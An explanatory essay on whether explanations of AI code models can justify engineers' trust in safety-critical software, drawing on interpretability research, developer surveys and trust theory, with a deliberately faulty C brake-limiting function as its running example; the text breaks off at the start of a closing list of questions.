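# Explanations of AI code models as grounds for trust in safety-critical software

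## What are code models, and what does safety-critical software demand?

A code model, sometimes called a "code intelligence model" or "neural code model", is a machine-learning model that takes in or produces program code. Programmers use code models to complete lines, write functions from English descriptions, translate code between programming languages and look for mistakes. Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage. Its engineers have to show others, with evidence, that it is safe enough to use. This is difficult with a code model because its output comes with no usable account of how the model reached it. Many researchers have proposed explaining the outputs to address this problem.

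A developer can use a code model as a generator, which writes or changes code, or as a detector, which assesses code, for example by flagging a function as vulnerable. The same model can do both. Either way, the product contains ordinary program text, which engineers can read, test and analyse whatever its origin. A neural network that runs inside the finished product, such as one that recognises pedestrians for an automatic braking system, raises different questions because the model itself operates on the road and no program text spells out its decisions.

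### How a code model reads and writes

A language model receives code as tokens, small pieces of text that are often parts of words. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, also starts by splitting text into tokens, but it follows the grammar of the programming language. It always divides `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, whether or not there are spaces between them. A code model's tokens are instead based on statistics about which characters tend to occur together. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which is split into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot doesn't change the program's meaning, but the tokens become the dot and the whole word. In this example, adding the space changed the model's translation of the program from wrong to correct.

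Such flips are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues tested nine models on programs whose spacing and naming style they had changed without changing the meaning. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 6.09% of the altered inputs, and on up to 60% under one kind of change.

Once the text is in tokens, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does. In a generator, the calculation produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a function of sixty tokens takes sixty rounds. A detector may produce a single probability that the code has a defect. A large language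 model asked to review code writes its verdict in words, one token at a time, like any other text.

### From CodeBERT to coding agents

Much of the research on explaining code models concerns models that are small by today's standards. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained a model with 125 million weights on functions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training set covered six programming languages and held 2.1 million functions with a written description and 6.4 million without. In one exercise, they hid 15% of the tokens and had the model fill the gaps using the text on either side. In another, the model had to spot tokens that a helper program had swapped in. Neither exercise needs human labels, which allowed the training set to be so large.

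CodeBERT converts code into lists of numbers and does not write programs on its own. Researchers fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples with known answers, to sort inputs into classes. Feng and colleagues did this to decide whether a description matched a function. Sorting functions into defective and sound ones is the same kind of task. In *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 studies of code models and concluded that explanations of generated code needed more work than explanations of classifications such as defect prediction.

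Models that generate code have since become the field's main focus. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that success rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with tests that check the answers, rose from single digits to over 95%. The larger code-specific models that Li and colleagues tested have 32 or 33 billion weights, more than 250 times as many as CodeBERT. By 2026 the leading tools were agents. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Kiro, and describes systems that plan a task, use tools and make intermediate decisions, whereas earlier tools mostly completed or generated code.

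When a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifies a function as defective, an explanation has to account for only one output. An agent that rewrites the same function may first have read other files, run tests and abandoned some attempts, and each step consists of many tokens. Findings about explanations of small classifiers may therefore not apply to agents.

### Why nobody can read the weights as a program

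A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) called code models black boxes and contrasted them with human developers, who can explain their deductions about a program and state them in a form that others can test.

A code model is a black box even when its developer has published the weights. Anyone can then print all of them and repeat every multiplication, but the numbers do not stand for anything a person would recognise. No single weight expresses a condition the way a line of code such as `if (request < 0)` does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that come out of it, and that the result is a dense web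 of connections.

Some researchers have tried to train models that people can understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. They then looked for the parts that closed a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The whole mechanism had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responded to quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later layer carried this information to the end of the text. They also found that the model matched brackets in nested lists by averaging over all the preceding text. From this they predicted that it would make mistakes on long lists, and it did.

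A programmer who has read a program can make that sort of prediction about it. Here, a researcher needed about a day of work to understand each mechanism, on tasks that Gao and colleagues had chosen for their simplicity. Making a model sparser without increasing its total size also makes it less capable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Nobody has a readable version of the models that developers use.

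### What makes software safety-critical

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched downwards without a command from the pilots. EASA, the European aviation regulator, linked the event to a weakness that a software update had introduced into a computer that controls the wing and tail surfaces governing roll and pitch. The US regulator, the FAA, described the loss of altitude as brief and limited, but its *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warned that the same malfunction could move the elevator far enough to overload the structure and end safe flight. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, cites 15 reported injuries and says around 6,000 aircraft, more than half the world's fleet of the type, needed an urgent fix.

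In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 cars because of a change to the software in their brake control module. The company described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. If a driver coasted downhill for at least a minute and a half in a driving mode called B-Mode or One Pedal Drive, without touching the brake pedal, the brakes might build up no pressure when the driver next pressed it. The car gave no warning. Volvo had received three reports of accidents, none with injuries. It received the first complaint about the symptom on 13 May, and its engineers did not manage to reproduce it until 11 June.

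The medical case is an infusion pump, which feeds fluids and drugs into a patient at a set rate. According to *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, a notice from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, the Ivenix pump could freeze if a nurse typed a rate that was above the drug's limit and began with two zeros, such as 0010. Reprogramming a pump this way could interrupt treatment. The FDA put the recall, which also covered a battery fault, in its most serious class.

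Nothing in these notices connects the faults, which are ordinary software faults, with a code model. The car and the pump show why ordinary use is weak evidence of safety, because their software worked until someone coasted for ninety seconds or typed two zeros. A code model's score on HumanEval has a similar weakness. It is an average over a set of exercises, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular function is right.

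### A brake function and its assurance case

Suppose that a car's brake controller has a short function that receives a braking request, as a percentage of full braking, and must keep it between 0 and 100. Anything below 0 should come out as 0, anything above 100 should come out as 100, and everything else should pass through unchanged. In the programming language C it might look like this:

```c
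int limit_brake_request(int request)
{
    if (request < 0)
        return 0;
    if (request > 101)
        return 100;
    return request;
}
```

The second test compares the request with 101 when it should use 100, so a request of exactly 101 gets past both tests and comes out as 101. The mistake is easy to make because there are 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Every other input gives the right result, so a tester who tried −5, 0, 50, 100 and 150 would find no error. If the next part of the controller treats any request outside the range as corrupt data and ignores it, a driver who brakes hard enough to produce a request of 101 gets no braking from it.

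A generator may have written this function, or a person may have written it and a detector may have classified it as free of defects. Either way, somebody has to decide whether it can go into the car.

In safety engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. Engineers present the justification in an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the brake function, the claim could be that the output lies between 0 and 100 for every possible input. The argument gives the reasons the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Here it could be that the function has only three ways to finish, and that someone has checked the largest and smallest value each can return. The evidence would be the record of that check, along with test results, review notes or a mathematical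 proof. An assessor who did not write the code then checks whether the argument and evidence support the claim. Five passed tests are evidence, but they are not enough to establish a claim about every possible input.

The two uses of a code model affect this case differently. If a generator wrote the function, the claim about it doesn't change, and the engineers can examine it as they would any other function. If a detector passed the function, the engineers may want to offer the verdict as evidence, and the assessor will then ask how far the detector can be trusted. Safety standards address a similar question about conventional software tools through tool qualification.

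### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output that a person can follow. It may be a paragraph of text or a display that marks the tokens with the most influence on the output. If the detector passes the brake function and the display highlights the two comparisons, a reviewer would probably find that reassuring, since a careful person would look there too. But the detector may have relied on something else, such as the tidy layout or the word `limit` in the function's name.

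Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that this display could have. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when something serious depends on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

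Rabin and colleagues offer a case from code. They gave a small early model, Code2Vec, the body of a method from an Android phone app, and it correctly predicted the method's name, `onCreate`. A developer could justify that answer by pointing to the Android functions in the body, or to the way the method calls its parent version. Rabin and colleagues deleted the code piece by piece for as long as the prediction held. What survived was `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, with every trace of Android gone apart from the name itself, which was still there to copy. The developer's account is plausible, and the model did not need any of it. (Whether the model made some use of those clues when it had the full method is a harder question, and deletion alone cannot settle it.)

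Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging the faithfulness of explanations by asking people or by testing whether people work better with them. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need one. Explanations can also improve performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the displays with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

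Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be faithful in every case, and instead called for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a given kind of input. For the brake controller, it would be useful to know how reliable the detector's explanations are for short C functions with numerical limits.

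## Does opacity keep code models out of safety-critical work?

Researchers who want to explain code models often start by claiming that engineers in safety-critical fields hold back from using these models because nobody can see how they work. The argument has four steps.

1. People who build safety-critical software must be able to justify their trust in whatever they depend on. (Trust here means a willingness to depend on something when a mistake would be costly.)
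2. A code model is a black box, so it gives them no grounds for trust.
3. They therefore keep code models out of safety-critical work.
4. Explanations of the outputs would supply the missing grounds, and adoption would follow.

The third step is a claim about what engineers do, so surveys and interviews can test it. It doesn't follow from the first two. An engineer who doesn't know how a code model works may still have good grounds for trusting a function it wrote, after testing the function thoroughly. Other engineers may use generated code without good grounds for trusting it.

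### Who makes the argument, and on what evidence

Rabin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that opacity already got in the way of useful tools for ordinary software. They considered it a much bigger problem in safety- and security-critical applications, where a model might catch defects that conventional analysers miss. They also thought practitioners were unlikely to accept recommendations that came without evidence. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiments were on models and did not test whether practitioners would accept such recommendations.

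Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, call the black-box nature of language models "a major barrier" to their adoption in safety-critical domains. They argue that a developer can either accept generated code blindly and save time, or check it and lose the time saved. They conjecture that the best option lies in between, with each output accompanied by easily checked evidence of how far to trust it. Their method, FeatureSHAP, scores the parts of a prompt by their influence on the output. To evaluate it, they surveyed 37 professionals, all of whom already used language models in their daily programming. These professionals can judge whether an explanation helps them, but they are poorly placed to say what keeps others from using the models.

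In *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, Le and Le reviewed 59 studies of explainable AI in software engineering and wrote that opacity limits trust, verification and certification, especially in safety-critical domains. Their counts do little to support this claim. Only 8 of the studies specified a concrete role for the person who would use the explanation. Forty were aimed at developers or testers, and the other 19 covered architects, operators and compliance officers, whom Le and Le consider most affected by gaps in certification. The research seldom involves these people, so it can't establish what would persuade them.

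In *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity*, a paper about tuning software configurations, Rayegan and Menzies (2025) repeat a claim from earlier work that people hesitate to rely on AI tools they cannot understand. Melo (2026) is more careful in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, suggesting in a set of testable proposals that developers who cannot inspect the rationale for a suggestion may reject useful help or trust the system too much. If such excessive trust is common, opaque models would get into safety-critical products too easily instead of being kept out.

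The claim that opacity keeps code models out of safety-critical work is an assumption in all five works. None of them presents data on whether safety-critical teams avoid code models, or on the reasons given by teams that do.

### AI-written code in embedded products

Surveys on embedded software, which runs inside devices such as brake controllers and infusion pumps, provide the most direct test. RunSafe Security (2025) surveyed more than 200 professionals in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* (Help Net Security, January 2026) reports that 83% had put AI-generated code into production, either broadly or in limited cases, and nearly half were using it in several systems. *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality* (Smart Industry)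 adds that 80.5% used AI tools in embedded development.

There are good reasons to discount these figures. The company sells "cyberhardening technology" for embedded systems (Automation Magazine, *RunSafe Security Releases 2025 AI in Embedded Systems Report*, 2025), so it gains if customers believe that risky code is everywhere. The percentages also count respondents rather than code, and embedded software is a wider category than safety-critical software. Someone at a pump manufacturer could answer yes because a generator wrote part of a settings menu, even if people wrote every line that controls the dose. But the discount would have to be very large to support the claim that opacity keeps code models out. If half of those who said yes had only harmless code in mind, about two in five of all respondents would still have put AI-written code where a fault could do harm.

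Security was the most common primary concern, named by 53% of respondents, followed by debugging and maintainability, then regulatory uncertainty and the reuse of insecure patterns. The inability to see inside the model is not among the concerns that Help Net Security reported, although this may partly reflect the answer choices that RunSafe Security offered. 96% of respondents were confident that they could find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code with their existing tools. They may well be overconfident, but they expect to base their trust on examining the code, which they can do even if the model is opaque.

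*Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), a smaller survey with no vendor interest, gives limited support to the same conclusion. Of its 131 software professionals, 37 worked on embedded systems. Participants used language models to write code, fix bugs and draft unit tests. The survey was about people who use these models, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of adoption.

None of these surveys separates out the most critical code, such as an airliner's flight-control software. Code models may be rare there, but that alone would not show that opacity is the reason.

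### What engineers in these sectors describe

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a two-week pilot at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. Nine volunteer developers used an assistant on their own production work. It could write a function, edit one, or check code against a set of rules, and the developers could start the check themselves instead of letting the model decide whether to run it. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely.

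The best model's C code averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per function, against 2.45 for code that AUMOVIO's own engineers had written and shipped. Developers were more cautious about the generated code. Of the developers, one said it always conformed to the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Zinovyeva and colleagues think this caution was justified, because their checker rewards surface patterns. For example, it checks whether a function tests that a pointer refers to something before using it. An experienced engineer may omit that test because the calling function has already made sure, but the checker counts the omission as a violation. A generator that adds the test everywhere gets a better score without producing safer code.

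Five of the nine also rated the assistant's reasoning as accurate, and nobody called it inaccurate. These developers had some account of what the assistant was doing, but apparently it was not enough to make most of them fully confident in the result. This is suggestive at best, because there were only nine volunteers and the researchers were employed by AUMOVIO and Amazon, whose cloud service hosts the models. The checking tool was the most used of the three, but only by one vote. More interestingly, developers also ran it on code that people had written.

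In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held focus groups with ten senior experts at four companies, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. They identified fourteen challenges. Explainability appears in one of them, together with auditability, and the supporting evidence is an engineer at the machinery company who said that strict internal policies had blocked access to external AI tools. A clearer account of the model's outputs would not lift that restriction.

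The same experts did mention trust when Sun and Staron asked what hinders adoption. Their answers included fear of losing control and unease about software that behaves differently from one run to the next, alongside legal questions and the protection of intellectual property. The fear of losing control could be related to opacity, so the study doesn't entirely rule out opacity as an obstacle. All ten participants were also already involved in their companies' AI projects, so the study doesn't include the views of companies that had decided against adoption.

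Two older case studies concern trust in automation more generally. *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, May 2021) studied NASA. It predates the present generation of coding assistants, so it can't settle whether engineers avoid code models. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022) followed engineers at Ericsson, a telecoms company, as they began to use a machine-learning tool that assigns bug reports. Interviewees recalled several assignments that had lowered their trust, and several similar mistakes in a short time could damage it quickly. Misrouted bug reports create extra work rather than endangering lives, but people plausibly pay attention to a tool's mistakes in other settings too.

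### Would an explanation remove the other obstacles?

Wrong output is the obstacle raised most often. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) identify errors and artifacts below the required quality as the main problem with language models in safety-critical engineering. They warn against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. *EmbC-Test* (2026), a paper about testing embedded C code at Hydac Software, warns that generated tests may also contain subtle mistakes and create false confidence.

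An explanation might help a reviewer find a mistake, but it would not correct one. Suppose a generator wrote the brake function that lets a request of 101 through, and an explanation traced the faulty comparison to the words "between 0 and 100" in the prompt. The reviewer would have learned something about the model, but the function would still return 101. A test with the input 101 finds the fault directly. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) also check code without examining the model's workings. They gave six models four safety-related programming tasks, ran automated checks on the results, and compiled a catalogue of the most frequent faults for human reviewers to use.

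Violations of coding standards are even easier to find without an explanation of the model. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for C++ programs that compute checksums (numbers used to detect corrupted data) and fully comply with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a conventional analysis tool found 13 to 67 violations in each. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

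Those counts come from one prompt per chatbot and from models of early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones. They also make the code look worse than it was, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations were in a single line of test data. The procedure can still be used with current models, and it doesn't require knowing why a model wrote a line the way it did. The tool found the violations by analysing the program text, and when Umer pasted one back into ChatGPT, the revised code fixed it.

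However, code can follow the rules and still be wrong. One MISRA C++ rule requires a function to have a single exit, at its end. The brake function has three exits, so it would break this rule if it were C++. A developer could rewrite it with one exit without correcting the faulty 101.

Varying output is a separate problem from opacity. Participants told Sun and Staron that the same prompt can give different results on different runs, and new model versions make this worse. Car makers may have to maintain a system for ten years or more. "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM," one participant said, meaning that the team could archive the compiler. Vendors can also change a model, or the terms of access to it, at any time. An explanation covers one output of one version, so it doesn't solve these problems, and it also has to be archived.

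Changes in a model's output are less of a problem for code generators than for detectors. Once a team has stored a generated function, its text stays the same even if the model would later respond differently to the same prompt. But when a detector runs before every release, a new version of it may approve a function that the old version flagged.

Companies also lack an agreed route to certification. One of the experts saw a need to certify systems built on AI agents but did not know how to do it while the models kept changing. An explanation might help if an assessor would accept it as evidence, and Le and Le cite a framework called BabyFM that treats explanations as material for certification. But an explanation could not create the missing procedure or keep a model from changing after the assessor had approved it.

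Liability includes questions of ownership and licensing as well as blame. Engineers told Sun and Staron that they did not know who owns generated code and worried that it might violate a licence. Scores for the parts of a prompt don't address either concern, because the risk comes from what the model learned during training. On blame, Melo points out that a developer may be held responsible for an agent's work after many steps that they had no realistic chance to inspect. A record of what the agent read, changed and tested would help that developer, but it would not explain how the model arrived at those actions.

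Confidentiality also keeps some teams from using commercial models at all. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) reports that many teams with confidentiality obligations prefer open-source models that they have fine-tuned on in-house data. Explanations don't solve this problem and could make it worse, because some methods send a model many altered copies of the same input. A company that used these methods with an outside provider would be sending out its code repeatedly.

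### Where opacity does matter

No direct evidence supports the strong claim that opacity keeps code models out of safety-critical work, and a fair amount of evidence contradicts it. Engineers who build vehicles, medical equipment and industrial machinery already use code models. When they hesitate to use them, most of the reasons they give would still apply if every output came with a perfect explanation.

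A narrower version of the claim, about what engineers can do with a model's output, holds up better. Vitale and colleagues are right that checking this output uses up time that the model saved. The pressure on engineers is also growing. *EmbC-Test* describes embedded teams whose code output is rising faster than their capacity to verify it. Eventually someone will want to skip a check and will need a reason to think that this is safe.

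Engineers who use a model to generate code can usually avoid the question of whether to trust it by examining the code itself. This is harder with a model that detects defects. If the detector passes the brake function, the only way to check the verdict is to examine the function for defects, which is the work the detector was supposed to save. An engineer who wants to use the verdict in place of a review has to rely on it unchecked, and what they can see of the model's workings gives them no grounds for doing so. They may find grounds elsewhere, such as a record of how often the detector has missed defects in similar code. Opacity therefore matters only when engineers rely on unchecked outputs, because it prevents them from justifying that reliance by inspecting the model's workings.

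## When does an explanation justify trust?

Suppose the team building the brake controller has more code than it can review. One engineer wants to skip reviewing any function that the detector passes. The detector passes `limit_brake_request`, including the faulty 101, and its display highlights the two comparisons. Whether she may skip the review depends on why she is confident in the detector. People use "trust" to mean several things that bear on this question, and much of the disagreement about explanations comes from confusing them.

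### What it means to trust a detector

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An engineer is not vulnerable to a detector's wrong verdict if someone is going to prove the function correct anyway, so she has no need to trust the detector. She does need to trust it if the verdict replaces the review, because a missed fault could then leave a driver without brakes.

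Reliance is what an engineer does with the detector's verdict. Lee and See treat it as a behaviour separate from trust, because workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect it. An engineer facing a release deadline may skip the review even though she doubts the detector. A colleague may trust the detector completely and still do the review because company rules require it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the detector. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) ties it to a "contract", a statement of what the person trusts the model to do. A detector could be trustworthy for finding missing pointer checks but useless for finding wrong numerical limits, so "we trust the detector" means little unless it specifies a kind of defect.

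Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring a person's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If the engineer trusts the detector because it caught most of the mistakes her team planted, a worse version would catch fewer and her trust would fall. If she trusts it because the display looks professional, she would trust a worse version with the same display just as much. That trust is unwarranted even if the detector is excellent, though it would do no harm until the vendor released a bad update.

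Calibrated trust matches the system's capabilities. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. Suppose the detector catches 95% of missing pointer checks but only 40% of wrong limits, and the engineer trusts it equally for both. Her trust may be about right on average, but it is far too high for the brake function.

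Trust can also be at the right level by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded trust, which fits the system's real performance, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. An engineer who guesses correctly that the detector is reliable has well-grounded trust without justification. If the detector is unreliable but the engineer has read convincing forged test reports, their trust is justified but not well-grounded. An assurance case needs both kinds, since an assessor can't use a lucky guess.

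Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Melo applies the same principle to coding assistants, whose explanations should lead developers to accept useful suggestions and question uncertain ones. A display that made the engineer more willing to accept every verdict would make the car less safe whenever the detector was wrong.

### What software researchers have measured

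Research on code models has mostly ignored these distinctions. Baltes and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 2,670 papers that leading software-engineering conferences and journals published from 2022 to 2024. Of the 58 that mentioned trust, three defined it and one referred to an established model of trust. In a separate sample from information systems, a neighbouring field, 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model. The gap is very wide, though the comparison is rough because the two samples came from different searches.

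Some studies of AI assistants, including work by employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, treat trust as adoption of the tool or as the share of its suggestions that developers accept. By that measure, the engineer with the Friday deadline trusts the detector. A display that persuaded her to accept wrong verdicts would also count as building trust.

Baltes and colleagues point out two features of software work that make acceptance an especially poor measure. The harm from a bad decision often appears late and affects someone else, such as a security team or a user, so a developer can accept doubtful code at little personal risk. Developers may also accept code because they expect the team's tests to catch any problem, a habit that Baltes and colleagues call "trust laundering". In that case, they are trusting the tests. For the brake function, that trust would be misplaced if the tests were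 −5, 0, 50, 100 and 150, because the function passes all five.

### Why a good explanation can lower trust

*On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) examines the widespread assumption that making a system explainable is a suitable way to make people trust it. Some experiments support this assumption, but in others explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. The paper offers three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust: the person may already trust the system as much as possible, they may not understand the explanation or be able to use it to evaluate the system, or the explanation may reveal a problem.

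An explanation can also be useful by lowering trust. If the display showed that the detector passed the brake function because of the word `limit` in its name, the engineer should trust the detector less. Jacovi and Miller count greater distrust of an untrustworthy model among the aims of explanation. An experiment that measures only whether trust went up can't show whether an explanation was useful or misleading.

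Kästner and colleagues recommend designing for trustworthiness instead. They call a system trustworthy to a person if it works properly in its context and the person would be justified in believing so, which is a broader definition than Jacovi and Miller's. Whether the belief is justified depends on who the person is. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. An accurate explanation could supply the missing justification, even if the oncologist felt no more trust afterwards. Kästner and colleagues describe this as a theoretical point, because whether a belief would be justified does not depend on what people feel. Whether a particular explanation is accurate enough to justify a belief still needs testing.

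### What an explanation could add

The best argument for explanations is that they let an engineer check the model's reason as well as its result. Jacovi and Miller compare this to a doctor who cites respected studies. If the studies deserve that respect and support what the doctor says, the patient has better grounds for believing the doctor, even without understanding them.

An explanation can also expose right answers that a model reached for the wrong reasons. Medical researchers found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low. More accuracy tests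 on records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

Explanations may also help people predict failures. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that the model is more likely to be right on some kinds of input than on others. The model is no more accurate, but people now know when to use it. Research on industrial automation supports this. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant one, and that people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand. A detector that overlooks numerical limits could still be useful to a team that knew this and checked the limits another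 way.

### Three conditions

An explanation has these benefits only if it is faithful, that is, if it gives the reasons the model used. Otherwise, the engineer is checking reasoning that did not produce the code, and her predictions about failures will be wrong.

The person must also be able to judge the explanation. Jacovi and Miller's example is a small decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a short series of simple questions. Anyone can follow the steps, but if the task needs expert knowledge, a layperson can't tell which steps are reasonable and so gains no grounds for trust. A brake engineer has the opposite problem if she knows what a correct check looks like but can't interpret a score of 0.31 beside the token `101`. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) warn that explanations contribute to unjustified trust when they are presented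 as more rigorous or complete than they are.

The third condition is that the explanation bears on the property that matters, which for the brake function is that the output lies between 0 and 100 for every input. Suppose the highlighting is perfectly faithful and the two comparisons did have the most influence on the verdict. The engineer now knows which parts of the code mattered to the detector, but the detector still passed a function with a wrong number in one of those parts. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe how a model produced its output but do not supply good reasons for accepting it. A feature may have a large weight simply because that weight improved accuracy during training.

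Explanations of this kind are therefore more useful for undermining trust than for establishing it. If an explanation showed that the function's name influenced the model, that would be a clear warning, since a name can't keep a number below 100. Evidence that the comparisons influenced the model rules out that mistake but leaves many others possible.

### Trust based on a record

People also trust processes that they can't follow. Computer simulations, for example, involve far too many steps for anyone to check. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Under this position, called computational reliabilism, scientists don't need to inspect the steps, but they do need reasons to think that the process is reliable.

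Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons, which could apply to the detector as follows:

- **Verification and validation.** The team checks that the detector's software works as intended and compares its verdicts with known answers, for example on functions with known faults.
- **Robustness analysis.** The team looks at whether several different models reach the same verdict.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The team keeps a log of past verdicts and of the faults that came to light later.
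- **Expert knowledge.** Experienced engineers judge whether the detector suits the task.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation among the stronger sources and expert knowledge rather weak on its own. Robustness analysis needs care with code models because it depends on the models differing enough not to agree by accident, and Melo warns that AI agents built on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake.

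Durán has since extended computational reliabilism from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI. Medicine suits the argument because doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the most extensive operation for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On the reliabilist view, insisting on an explainable system when a more accurate opaque one is available can lead to avoidable deaths.

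The argument shows that an explanation is not necessary for justified trust, but it applies only partly to brake software. Doctors depend on trials because nobody understands the body well enough to work out what a drug will do. Engineers can understand the brake function much better, since anyone who knows C can find its fault by reading it. A good record could justify trust in the detector, but it would be a poor reason to ignore easily obtained evidence about the function itself.

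### Where a record runs out

Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one. Similarly, Jacovi and Miller argue that tests support trust only if the test cases match those the model will later be used on. A detector's past reliability may not carry over to a new model version or a project with different coding habits. The *TokDrift* experiments showed that even changes to spacing and names can affect it. The pneumonia network's excellent record also applied only to patients who were receiving the usual care.

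Rare failures are a separate difficulty because they leave little record. If one function in 500 has a wrong limit, a log of 1,000 verdicts gives the team only about two chances to see whether the detector catches this mistake. The team can get more evidence by planting wrong limits in sound functions, in line with Jacovi and Miller's suggestion of test sets for specific contracts, but it must then show that the planted mistakes resemble those that programmers and code generators make. Even a record with no failures supports only a limited claim about how rare they are.

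An explanation might do better here because it could reveal a dependence on function names before any faulty function slipped through. But she can't judge the explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, so she needs a record showing that the explanation method has been reliable for this model and this kind of code. Durán and Formanek accept that the methods used to establish reliability also need justification, and they leave open where the chain of justification ends. Using an explanation therefore shifts the need for a record from the detector to the explanation method, which is worth doing only if the method's record is stronger or easier to collect than the detector's.

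In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi start from the idea that trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it, so they connect the justification for trust with how much monitoring the system needs. An engineer who takes the time to study an explanation of every verdict is still monitoring the detector. She may catch more mistakes, but the explanations have not yet given her a reason to stop checking. They would if, after studying enough of them, she could say for which kinds of function the detector needs no further supervision.

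### A test for claims about explanations and trust

Anyone who reads that an explanation builds trust in a code model can ask five questions.
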